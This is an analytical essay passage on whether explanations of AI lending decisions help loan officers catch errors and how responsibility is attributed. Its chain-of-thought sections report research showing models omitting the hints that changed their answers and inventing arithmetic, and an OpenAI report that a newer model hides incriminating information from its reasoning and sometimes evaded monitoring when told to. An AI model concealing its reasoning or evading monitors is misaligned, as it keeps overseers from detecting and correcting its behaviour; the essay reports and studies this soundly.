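One existing method, LIME, works by approximation. For the upholsterer, it would create many slightly altered copies of her application, perhaps with some income moved from May to June, and run the model on each. It would then fit a much simpler formula to the results and identify which facts had the most weight. This can show, for example, that an image classifier has labelled a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it. Baum and colleagues think LIME's output is a good starting point for a reason explanation, though it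 is not one yet.

The simple formula describes how the model behaves for applications similar to the applicant's, not how it works inside. That is often enough for the officer. If moving income between months raises the score, she has learned what to check. But another formula might fit almost as well and give most of the weight to the applicant's average bank balance, which is low partly because of the empty months. The officer would check the balance, find that it is low, and sign. She would have been careful and still not have known what she was doing, so the next question should be who chose the explanation tool and whether they tested it.

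A bank can avoid this problem by using a simple scorecard that adds up points for each fact, because the officer can then read the actual reasons from the calculation. A language model's explanation of its own output raises further doubts, because it may not describe the computation at all.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An officer may be able to notice an error and still miss it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people do three sets of tasks with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their performance, but explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

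Other experiments have had better results. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes earlier research in which explanations selectively highlighted considerations that matched people's own reasoning. People who saw these explanations agreed with the AI more often but over-relied on it less often. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI help in evaluating tutors' feedback, reports mixed findings from earlier work. Explanations that were too complex, or unclear about uncertainty, sometimes misled people when the AI was wrong. In one experiment, causal explanations helped participants recognise that a system was unreliable. The same research found that incorrect visual and written explanations could mislead people more when they supported each other, and that participants were more likely to question the decision when the two conflicted.

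A likely difference is whether people had something to compare the explanation with. An explanation that only supports a recommendation can make a wrong answer more convincing. People are better able to object if they have their own reasons, or a second explanation that doesn't fit the first. The officer might accept "unstable income" as a sensible banking judgement, but she could compare "no income in February, March, August and November" with the tax return. Reading the return before seeing the score would probably also help her.

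This is an inference from experiments with different tasks and explanations, so a bank that tests its officers with known wrongful refusals should compare how many they catch when they see only the score and when they also see reasons. It should also count how many correct refusals the officers overturn, because an explanation that made them distrust every score would be no improvement.

Evidence that explanations can increase wrongful reliance doesn't refute Baum and colleagues, because an officer who skims a good explanation is still in a position to know what she is doing. An uncomfortable consequence is that a bank could add explanations, leave the number of wrongful refusals unchanged, and end up with officers who deserve more of the blame.

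### Explanations that move blame

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry that explanations, mainly those a system produces after a decision, will move blame away from designers. The philosopher T.M. Scanlon holds that people blame someone in response to that person's reasons for acting. Lima and colleagues suggest that software which appears to give its reasons may therefore seem blameworthy, though it is not a suitable target of blame.

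Explanations may also make the decision subject seem to have been in control. If the bank tells the upholsterer that evenly spread income would have got her the loan, it may seem that she could have evened out her income, even though she can't make people order sofas every month. Lima and colleagues give the similar example of an applicant who learns that she has too little collateral, which doesn't help her if she can't get more. They discuss operators only briefly, and suggest that those who use a system may absorb responsibility from its designers because they are closer to the harmful decision.

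Designers can take advantage of this because they choose which explanations people see. A provider that wanted to avoid questions about its training data could emphasise the applicant's finances in every letter. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect action.

They report no experiment of their own. They cite studies in which people blamed algorithms for harm, including one in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They also cite research showing that people consider reasons and intentions when they assign blame, and that even people with a background in AI misuse explanations. These findings make the worry plausible, but they don't show that adding an explanation changes whom people blame.

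Three of the four, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, later tested part of it in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whom a company's AI system had rejected for a job. One group got no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked experience, and a third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

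The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much participants blamed anyone. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the system. Differences between the three versions accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the company. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system classified Taylor as non-critical although she had symptoms of a heart attack. Participants again blamed the developer most when the explanation was sexist, while blame for the hospital depended more on whether Taylor died.

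These results count against the idea that any explanation shifts blame to the machine. Blame depended on the explanation's content, and participants blamed the developer more when the explanation exposed discrimination. But the first study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a smaller shift. Participants rated organisations and software, not Taylor or an individual operator, so the studies did not test the worry about people like the upholsterer and the loan officer. The sexist explanation was also deliberately blatant, and Lima and colleagues acknowledge that a real employer would not give one.

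Another reply, which doesn't depend on how people react, is that designers can keep their duties whatever anyone explains to the officer or the applicant. The provider should have tested its score on seasonal incomes, and showing the officer a list of reasons doesn't reduce that duty. The officer can become culpable without the provider becoming less so, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide.

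Lima and colleagues largely agree in their 2022 paper. They say designers should take responsibility for their systems, partly because designers often have the most money to compensate victims. But they doubt designers will accept enough responsibility voluntarily, so they want the law to set out the duties of designers, users and decision subjects in advance. They still consider explanations necessary for responsible use, but they prefer models that people can understand directly to explanations added afterwards.

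The reply settles who ought to answer, but it doesn't stop a bank from using an explanation selectively. After a complaint, the bank could show that the officer's screen listed the empty months. This would be good evidence that she could have caught the error in one file, but the bank would be leaving out that the provider could have caught it earlier, for every applicant with a seasonal income.

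## What intermediate reasoning steps do and do not explain

A provider can attach an explanation to a score after the software has computed it, and the score will be the same whether the explanation is right or wrong. Many systems also produce readable intermediate steps, such as a question for the officer, a value for "seasonal income", or a paragraph in which a language model works through the application. Such a step helps to explain the result only if the result depends on it. Steps that come before the result look like better evidence than an explanation added later, but their timing doesn't show that the result depends on them. One can test this by changing the step, leaving everything else alone, and running the rest of the process again. If the upholsterer's refusal comes out the same whatever the step contains, the refusal didn't depend on that step.

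### Questions put to a human

Chiodo and colleagues argue that an opaque process is easier to explain when it includes real queries, meaning questions whose answers change which outputs remain possible. To ask a person a question, the software has to put part of its unfinished work into terms she can understand, and her reply is readable too. At the bank where the officer can only stop the letter, the whole process from application to refusal is one black box. Where she chooses the outcome, the process has one readable point, at the end. Where the software asks her about the empty months, then the yearly total, then the spring contract, the computation becomes several smaller black boxes joined at points anyone can read. Chiodo and colleagues expect that with very many questions, the opaque parts will shrink proportionately until people understand the whole process very well.

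Asking many intermediate questions doesn't guarantee that the record explains the decision. A loan officer might answer thirty easy questions about documents, and the software might then do nearly all the weighing. The part that decided the loan would be as opaque as it was without the questions.

A readable question also doesn't necessarily reveal why the software asked it. Suppose the software asks whether the upholsterer is likely to get her spring contract again. The question would be worded the same way whether the repayment plan depends on that contract or the software asks everyone in her postcode because of some pattern in old defaults.

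A record of the exchange is better evidence of what the officer's answer changed. If the bank has kept the application and the version of the software it used, it can rerun the process with "no" in place of "yes". If the loan is then refused, the result depended on her answer, although the new answer may also lead to questions she was never asked. Chiodo and colleagues warn that software could act against an answer. Such a query still counts as real because the result depends on it, so an auditor has to check that the result changed in the direction the officer intended.

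### Features that people have named

An ordinary neural network goes straight from raw data to a prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a readable step into the model itself. Their design has two parts. The first, g, takes the input x and estimates a list of features that people have named in advance. The second, f, receives only that list and computes the prediction from it:

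prediction = f(g(x))

In one application, x is an X-ray of a knee, the features are ten clinical findings such as bone spurs, and the prediction is arthritis severity on a four-level scale. The list is a bottleneck because the model predicts severity from those ten values alone.

Suppose the upholsterer's bank used such a model, with features including "has stopped trading" and "yearly income covers the repayments". The officer sees that the model has given "has stopped trading" a high value, presumably because of the four empty months. The upholsterer's order book shows her that this is false, so she sets the value to zero, leaves the others alone, and f recomputes the result. If the loan is now approved, she knows that the refusal depended on this feature and that the model's mistake was in reading the bank statements. If the loan is still refused and the other features look right, the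 fault is probably in how f weighs them, which she can't repair by correcting features.

She has learned something about the model that may not be true of the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could help a model predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would not affect the disease.

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error of a little over 0.4 of a grade. Correcting just two features reduced the error to about 0.3. The researchers made these corrections themselves, using values that radiologists had already recorded in the data, so the result assumes an operator who always supplies the right value. The readable step reduced accuracy in a second task, identifying 200 species of bird, where the bottleneck models got between 20% and 24% of the photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for the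 ordinary network.

One of the knee models became slightly less accurate when the researchers corrected its feature values. In training, they had given much more weight to the final grade than to the features, so the model's value for bone spurs no longer matched actual bone spurs very closely, and substituting the true value caused errors in the second part of the model.

Hidden information can also leak through the features. A model's value for a feature is often a decimal, so two applicants might get 0.71 and 0.74 for "seasonal income". If the provider trains both parts together, the first part can learn to encode something else in that small difference, such as the applicant's postcode, and the second part can learn to use it. The officer would see "probably seasonal" in both cases. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the features such models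 learned did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Some designers also add a direct path from the input to the prediction, because no list of features is complete. The officer can then no longer rely on correcting a feature to correct the prediction, since the same information may also reach it through the direct path.

Leakage is still a problem for newer versions. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes several remedies, including models that represent how features vary together, so that correcting "has stopped trading" can also adjust "has no orders". *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a test that a bank could copy, in which the tester enters correct values for the features and then deliberately wrong ones. If a model relies on its features, correct values should improve its predictions and wrong values should worsen them. A model that bypasses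 its features will respond less to either. If the bank entered "has stopped trading" for a hundred thriving upholsterers and most still got their loans, it should stop treating the list of features as an explanation.

### A language model's chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a language model generates before its final answer. Working through a problem in steps often improves the answer, but the model's design does not guarantee that the answer depends on the text, even though the text reads like an account of how the model reached it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain, and unfaithful when some of it goes directly from the prompt to the answer. A strict concept bottleneck blocks this direct route, but a language model can still draw on the whole prompt when it produces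 its answer.

Researchers can test for the shortcut by editing the chain of reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude, Anthropic's language model, in which researchers cut chains short, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them. If a serious mistake in the middle of the chain doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

Another method is to plant a hint. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, notes the answer, then asks it again with an added line such as "the answer is C". If the model's answer changes to C, the hint caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model produced a derivation that ended in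 4 and included some invented arithmetic.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025). According to a summary by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint that had changed its answer in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which also summarises the paper, mentions six kinds of hint and gives a rate well under 20%. The summaries may be averaging over different sets of results, but in both, most chains of thought left out the hint.

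Those models are old, but the problem persists. Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (December 2025) found that models systematically underreported hints in a study of more than 9,000 test cases. The problem also occurs when researchers have not planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that supported the same answer to contradictory questions, such as answering "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations by changing details of the prompt, and found chains that omitted important parts of the model's decision.

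How much the answer depends on the chain varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that chains tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer right, and that models sometimes keep generating text long after their answer is fixed. Research summarised in *One Faithful Pass* found that answers depend more on the chain when problems are harder and when models are trained specifically for reasoning. If this holds for lending, a chain will be least informative about easy refusals, which the model could produce without it.

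### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought explains a model's conclusion only if its steps are sound, causally affect the conclusion, and include every relevant factor that affected it. A chain can contain unsound steps even when the answer is right. In one example, the model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, a few lines later without comment. A reader who followed the written steps would have got a different answer.

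The paper also raises concerns about how people use chains of thought. It estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat it as a way of interpreting a model, as do 16 of the 42 papers on medicine. It supports keeping chain of thought as a means of communication, but calls for experiments on the model's internal computation before anyone relies on chain of thought as an explanation.

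Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of simultaneous operations, so any account in sentences has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava found that, in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to generate more text.

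This is a fair objection to calling such chains false, but it doesn't help the upholsterer much. If the bank refused her because of her postcode and the chain discusses only her empty months, every sentence in it could be true and she would still send the bank the wrong evidence. She needs the chain to include the deciding fact, and the hint test measures something close to whether chains do this.

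The disagreement also shows that "faithful" means little unless the test is named. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that methods for making reasoning chains more faithful target a particular measure, and that the gains may not carry over to another. A bank whose provider advertises faithful reasoning should ask which measure the provider used and whether the provider tried it on loan applications.

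### Reading the chain for warning signs

Even an incomplete chain can give a useful warning. If a model writes that the applicant is self-employed and that it will therefore skip the income check, the bank should investigate, whether or not that sentence influenced the result. Researchers call a chain monitorable to the extent that a reader can detect the behaviour they are looking for. *Lie to Me* describes research showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because its chains omit key factors. According to *One Faithful Pass*, Yanda Chen and colleagues concluded from their hint study that monitoring can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

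Companies that build language models rely on this kind of monitoring to supervise them. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called it valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reports. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests, it sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. The model's system card, a longer technical document, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", and The Stack quotes it as saying that monitorability was lower at most output lengths.

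OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The company says it found no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary text, and it continues to monitor chains of thought as an additional safeguard. These findings all come from OpenAI's own tests, though it had little reason to exaggerate the one about monitorability.

Some outside experts worry more about what other companies will do. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and so can do more work without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this could set a precedent and eventually result in models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

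Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested. If a bank upgrades its model, the paragraphs on the officer's screen could look much the same but let her or anyone else detect less from them.

### Do visible steps help people find errors?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge an AI system's answers to eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems themselves. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

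| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that the full chain of thought raised acceptance of correct answers but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better, but acceptance of wrong answers still rose by less than four percentage points, and the groups were small.

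Participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. This somewhat supports Baum and colleagues' view that an officer should see the considerations for and against a recommendation. But a different model wrote those arguments after the first model had answered, so they did not record how the first model reached its answer. A text can apparently help people find errors in an answer without explaining any of the computation that produced it.

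The loan officer's position differs because she often knows something the software doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied this situation with 752 people who played hiring managers. Each first made 20 decisions about candidates from ratings of education and experience, the same information the AI system had. For another 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other two ratings, and the researchers told them the AI system did not have it. Participants always made their own decision before seeing the AI system's recommendation.

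With this extra knowledge, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI system 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% of the time for those who saw a short version of its reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long one. The extra knowledge improved accuracy in all three groups, but by 18.2 points without visible reasoning and only 15.0 points with the long version. Some of that difference may arise because visible reasoning had already helped people slightly in the first 20 decisions, leaving them less to gain. The task was also artificial, because a formula determined who should be hired. Still, the result is worrying for a bank that expects its officer to use the tax return, because these participants knew exactly what the system was missing and deferred to it more anyway when they saw its reasoning.

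People also miss some kinds of error more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a moral scenario with a model's reasoning chain and verdict. Most of the chains contained a planted error. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the chains that had none. Their trust in the system was closely tied to whether they agreed with its verdict, and a confident tone made them less likely to notice a problem.

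Omissions were also the most common error in chains that models produced without interference, and the hint tests find them too. An officer who reads a chain carefully is therefore still likely to miss the most common fault. Changing the application and running the model again is a better way to find it.

### After the refusal

Suppose the upholsterer complains, and the bank hands over everything it saved. If the software displayed questions to the officer, the log records the questions, her answers and when she gave them. If a rerun with a different answer results in approval of the loan, that is evidence that she had some control over the outcome. It doesn't show that she knew this. She might have answered "no" to the question about the spring contract without knowing that the loan depended on it.

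If the bank used a concept bottleneck, the saved values might show that the model had marked the upholsterer as no longer trading. Running f again with the right value would show whether that mistake caused the refusal, and the log would show whether the officer had the chance to correct it. The values can't rule out her postcode as a factor unless someone has tested the model for leaks.

A saved chain of thought, like any explanation on the officer's screen, is evidence of what she could have read before she signed. It doesn't prove that the model recommended refusal because of the four empty months it mentions, or that the postcode had no influence because it goes unmentioned. To test the postcode's influence, an investigator would have to run the model many times with each of two postcodes, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and compare how often it recommends refusal.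 That requires the exact model and prompt, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then. The saved text may also be only a summary of the chain, since Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries.

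## The claimed trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing it

Chiodo and colleagues think a log of every question and answer may not help much in finding out who was responsible for the upholsterer's refusal. They claim that in any process with a human in it, making the process easier to explain "hinders clear attribution of responsibility, and vice versa". They call this trade-off unavoidable and expect it to matter most in involved interaction, where the software and the officer alternate over several real queries.

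Other writers assume that explaining a decision helps to attribute it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that people must be able to trace a system's reasoning before they can assign responsibility for harm it has done. *Explainability matters* (2025), on liability in healthcare, calls explainability the key to a framework for responsibility. Liu and Xu expect precise attribution from logs that record the input data, the software version and every human intervention.

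The argument for the trade-off is that each real query gives an investigator another step to read but also lets the process branch. The officer's answer changes what the software does next, and the software's next question changes how she sees the application and therefore how she answers. After several rounds, Chiodo and colleagues argue, it may be impossible to work out what effect she had on the result, even with a full log. They think attribution is fairly simple in endpoint action, because an investigator can point to a decision to use the software and a decision about what to do with its output.

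This argument covers only one way of making a process explainable, which is asking a human more questions. A bank could instead use a scorecard that adds up points for each fact, and have an officer make the final decision. The bank could then easily explain the calculation and identify the decision-maker. So explanation and attribution don't always conflict, and the "vice versa" is wrong as a general rule. The narrower claim that adding real queries makes attribution harder is more plausible.

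### Prediction and explanation

In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Chiodo and colleagues use another premise, that predictability is "the same as explainability of what has happened". They point out that involved interaction is less predictable than endpoint action, because the human's answers can send the computation down more paths. If this premise were true, extra queries would make a process harder to explain as well as harder to attribute, so a bank that added them would face no trade-off. The premise also conflicts with their argument that extra queries make the process more transparent.

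Prediction and explanation are different. Nobody could have predicted that the officer would say the upholsterer's customers pay by the job, but her answer helps to explain the repayment plan. Conversely, a bank might notice that its model nearly always refuses people with four empty months, and correctly predict the next refusal without knowing why.

The main text of the later version omits the sentence equating the two, but keeps the trade-off. The claim is more coherent without that sentence, as long as "explainability" doesn't cover everything one might want to explain. More queries can make the course of a decision easier to follow while making it harder to isolate what the officer contributed. Similarly, someone reading the transcript of a long negotiation can follow every exchange and still not know which concession produced the deal.

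Chiodo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the "indeterminism of the computation tree", which maps every path the process could take. Many paths are open before the officer answers any questions. In their own formalism, however, her answers determine which path the software takes, and a log records those answers. After the refusal, the investigator therefore knows what happened, but not what would have happened on the other paths. How easily she can find that out depends on the design.

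### Two questions and two rules

Suppose the officer has to enter in the software whether the upholsterer's yearly income covers the repayments and whether she is likely to get her spring contract again. The officer wrongly enters "no" for both, and the software refuses the loan. One bank requires two "yes" answers to approve a loan, while another requires only one.

| Income covers repayments? | Contract likely? | Bank that requires both | Bank that accepts either |
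|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Refusal | Refusal |
| Yes | No | Refusal | Loan |
| No | Yes | Refusal | Loan |
| Yes | Yes | Loan | Loan |

Both banks have the same log. Correcting one answer leaves the upholsterer's loan refused at the first bank, while correcting either answer gets her the loan at the second.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to put a number on this difference. Their degree of responsibility measures how close an event came to deciding the outcome by itself:

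degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on this event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If she wins by 5 votes to 4, each of her voters is decisive and has a degree of 1.

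At the bank that requires both, the other answer would have to change before either "no" became decisive, so k is 1 and each "no" has a degree of 1/2. At the bank that accepts either, k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The officer answered the same questions in the same way, so the difference comes entirely from the rule. Chockler and Halpern assume that whoever calculates the degree knows how the outcome depends on its causes, so an investigator who had the log but not the rule could not calculate either figure.

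The example also shows that an extra query does not always make attribution less clear. Suppose both banks originally asked only about income, and a "no" meant refusal. That answer had a degree of 1. Adding the question about the contract lowers the degree to 1/2 at the first bank but leaves it at 1 at the second.

The order of the questions doesn't affect these figures, but it does affect which queries are real. At the bank that requires both, the first "no" makes refusal certain. The second question can no longer change the result, so it isn't a real query, yet the second "no" still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Whether a query is real depends on what is still undecided when the software asks it, while the degree of responsibility compares the finished decision with alternatives to it. Counting real queries is therefore sometimes a wrong way to judge how much each answer mattered.

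The degrees are not shares either, since the two at the second bank add up to 2. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes an alternative that weighs contributors against one another. Suppose a loan needs approval from a manager and from at least one of two officers, and all three say no. Each has a degree of 1/2, because each would have needed one other person to say yes as well for the loan to be granted. But the manager belongs to both of the pairs that could have granted the loan, while each officer belongs to only one. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a result among the people who produced it, therefore gives the manager 2/3 and each officer 1/6.

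In the two-question case, one officer gave both answers. If two officers had answered one question each, each could say that changing her answer alone would not have prevented the refusal at the stricter bank. A single officer can't say this, because she could have changed both answers. If an investigator treats the pair of answers as one choice, that choice has a degree of 1 at both banks. Chockler and Halpern note that choosing the variables for such a model can be less obvious than working out how they depend on one another. An investigator needs to separate the answers if she wants to improve the questions, but not if she only wants to know whether the officer could have prevented the refusal.

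### A question the officer never answered

Two fixed questions are not involved interaction in the strict sense, because the bank set their number in advance. Chiodo and colleagues could fairly object that the example is too easy, since the difficulty they describe arises when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Suppose the software's first question is whether the upholsterer's customers pay by the job. The officer answers "no", and the next question is whether a bank statement is missing. She answers "no" again, and the software refuses the loan. An investigator reruns the process with "yes" as the first answer. The second question is now whether the spring contract is likely to come again. The officer never had to answer that question, so the log doesn't contain her answer.

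The investigator could ask the officer now, but her answer may differ from the one she would have given then. She also knows about the complaint and may want to protect herself. A colleague who hasn't heard about the case could answer instead. The colleague's reply wouldn't show what the first officer would have said, but it would give some idea of what a competent officer would have, which may be more useful for judging fault.

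A third option is to try every possible answer. If all the new paths end in refusal, the first "no" made no difference. If they all end in a loan, it was decisive. If only some do, the investigator can state the exact condition, for example, that the upholsterer would have got the loan if the officer had said that her customers pay by the job and that the contract was likely. That leaves part of the question open, but it is much more informative than saying that the human and the machine were entangled.

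Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of paths. Ten questions give 1,024 paths, which a computer can try easily, but thirty give more than a billion. If the officer can type whatever she likes, or nothing limits the number of questions, nobody can try every path. A rerun might also run forever, and no general method can determine in advance whether it will.

How the questions influenced the officer is even harder to reconstruct. Being asked about a missing statement might have made her suspicious of the whole file. Rerunning the software can't show whether it did, because the software doesn't reproduce her thinking. The bank could give the same files to many officers, vary the order of the questions and compare their answers, but this would measure an average effect, not what happened in the upholsterer's case.

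The same problem exists when an officer makes a single choice at the end. She sees a score and selects "refuse", and the log shows that she made the decision but not whether she would have refused without the score. Involved interaction at least records some of the influence between human and machine, while in endpoint action most of it happens in the officer's head.

### Measuring the human's share over many decisions

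Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a human contributes on average over many decisions. They start from entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome Z,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each possible result. If refusal and approval are equally likely, H(Z) is 1 bit. If every application ends the same way, it is 0. The human's share is the fraction of the uncertainty that remains once one knows what the automation did. When the software only makes a recommendation Y and the human decides, the formula is:

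human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Suppose the software recommends loans for half of 1,000 applicants and refusals for the rest. The officer reverses one in ten recommendations of each kind. Half of the applicants still get loans, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 90% confidence, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The officer's share is therefore about 0.47. The table gives the result for other officers who receive the same recommendations.

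| What the officer does | Decisions that match the recommendation | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 100% | 0 |
| Reverses one in fifty | 98% | 0.14 |
| Reverses one in ten | 90% | 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0 |

An officer who always follows the recommendation has a share of 0, even if she could change every decision. This fits the bank whose officers apply a cut-off to the score. But the last two rows show that the measure has little to do with good judgement. The coin-tosser gets the maximum because nobody can predict her decisions from the software's output, while the officer who reverses everything gets 0 because her decisions are perfectly predictable from it. An officer who studies each file and happens to agree with a good system also gets 0. A low share is a reason to look at how an officer works, but it doesn't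 prove that she neglected her job.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies targets and leaves the final decision to a human. They assume a rational operator who knows how reliable the system is, so she relies on it more as it improves. When the system is more than twice as good as she is at distinguishing targets from other objects, her share of influence on the result falls below 20%, and at three times as good it is close to 0. If the two are equally good, her share is 40–60% when both are very accurate and 60–80% when both are poor. The results are the same whether she must authorise an attack or can only veto one, because the model ignores time. The figures are calculated rather than observed in real operators, but they suggest that a person can easily be identified as having made the final decision and still have had very little influence on the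 result.

Douer and Meyer consider the degree of responsibility unsuitable for designing systems because it applies to one known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over future cases. Their own measure, however, requires many decisions under stable conditions. Nobody can calculate it from the upholsterer's refusal alone, and a bank whose model changes every night would have to keep recalculating it.

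### Causal share and fault

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events, one for the information behind a decision and one for how reasonable the action was. In its worked example, a warning alone implies a 72% probability of a real problem, while the operator's own observation alone implies 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the figure from her observation, so her share of the information is 79%. She ignores the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. Her action still gets the maximum score for reasonableness because it had the better expected result given what she knew.

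She therefore had a large causal share in a bad outcome but was not at fault. The 79% is based on the assumption that she combined the evidence as an ideal reasoner would, so it measures how much her observation should have counted. If the loan officer had the tax return but never opened it, such a figure could show that important evidence was available to her, but not that she used it.

Chockler and Halpern make a related distinction with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, the degree of responsibility he should expect given what he knows. In legal arguments, what a person should have known may matter more than what he did know.

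The same calculation works for two loan officers who each answer one question. Suppose an officer expects her colleague to say "no" and thinks it equally likely that the bank requires both "yes" answers or accepts either. Her degree of blame for the refusal is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, whichever rule the bank uses. This doesn't measure culpability, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken. The ¾ would be the same for a careless officer and one who had checked everything. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) says that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. That is evidence about people's judgements and doesn't show whom they ought to blame.

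Suppose both officers at the stricter bank answered "no" without looking at the file. Each can truthfully say that the upholsterer would have been refused anyway. If this excused them both, neither would be responsible for a wrongful refusal that their carelessness caused. Under the legal test for causal contribution, an act counts if it was a necessary element in a sufficient set of conditions. Each "no" passes this test, because one "no" is enough for a refusal under this bank's rule. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the test with the definition of causality that underlies the degree of responsibility.

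Both officers can also be fully answerable. The upholsterer can ask each of them why she said "no", and a good answer from one doesn't reduce the other's obligation to answer. Extra questions can even make answerability more precise. The upholsterer can ask why an officer thought the spring contract was unlikely, and whether she looked at the order book first, instead of asking why she refused the loan. People can judge whether that answer was careless without reconstructing every other path the process could have taken.

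If the screen never showed the officer what would follow from a "no", she may be to blame for a careless answer but not fully to blame for the refusal. The people who wrote the rule and the questions then have something to explain too. The difficulty of isolating her effect matters most for liability, which usually requires proof of what caused the harm. However, where such proof was impossible, courts have sometimes divided liability according to how much each party contributed to the risk.

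### What "unavoidable" can mean

The claim that the trade-off is unavoidable is false if it means that every gain in explainability makes attribution harder. The scorecard is a counterexample, and so is the bank that added a second question without reducing responsibility for the first answer.

A weaker version of the claim is true. If later questions depend on earlier answers and their number is unlimited, even a perfect log may not show what would have happened if the human had replied differently. The log lacks replies to questions the human was never asked, and there may be too many possible replies to try. This limits causal attribution only in some designs, and a bank can choose a different one. If it uses 20 fixed yes-or-no questions, an investigator can run the software on all 1,048,576 sets of answers, which takes about three hours at a hundred runs per second.

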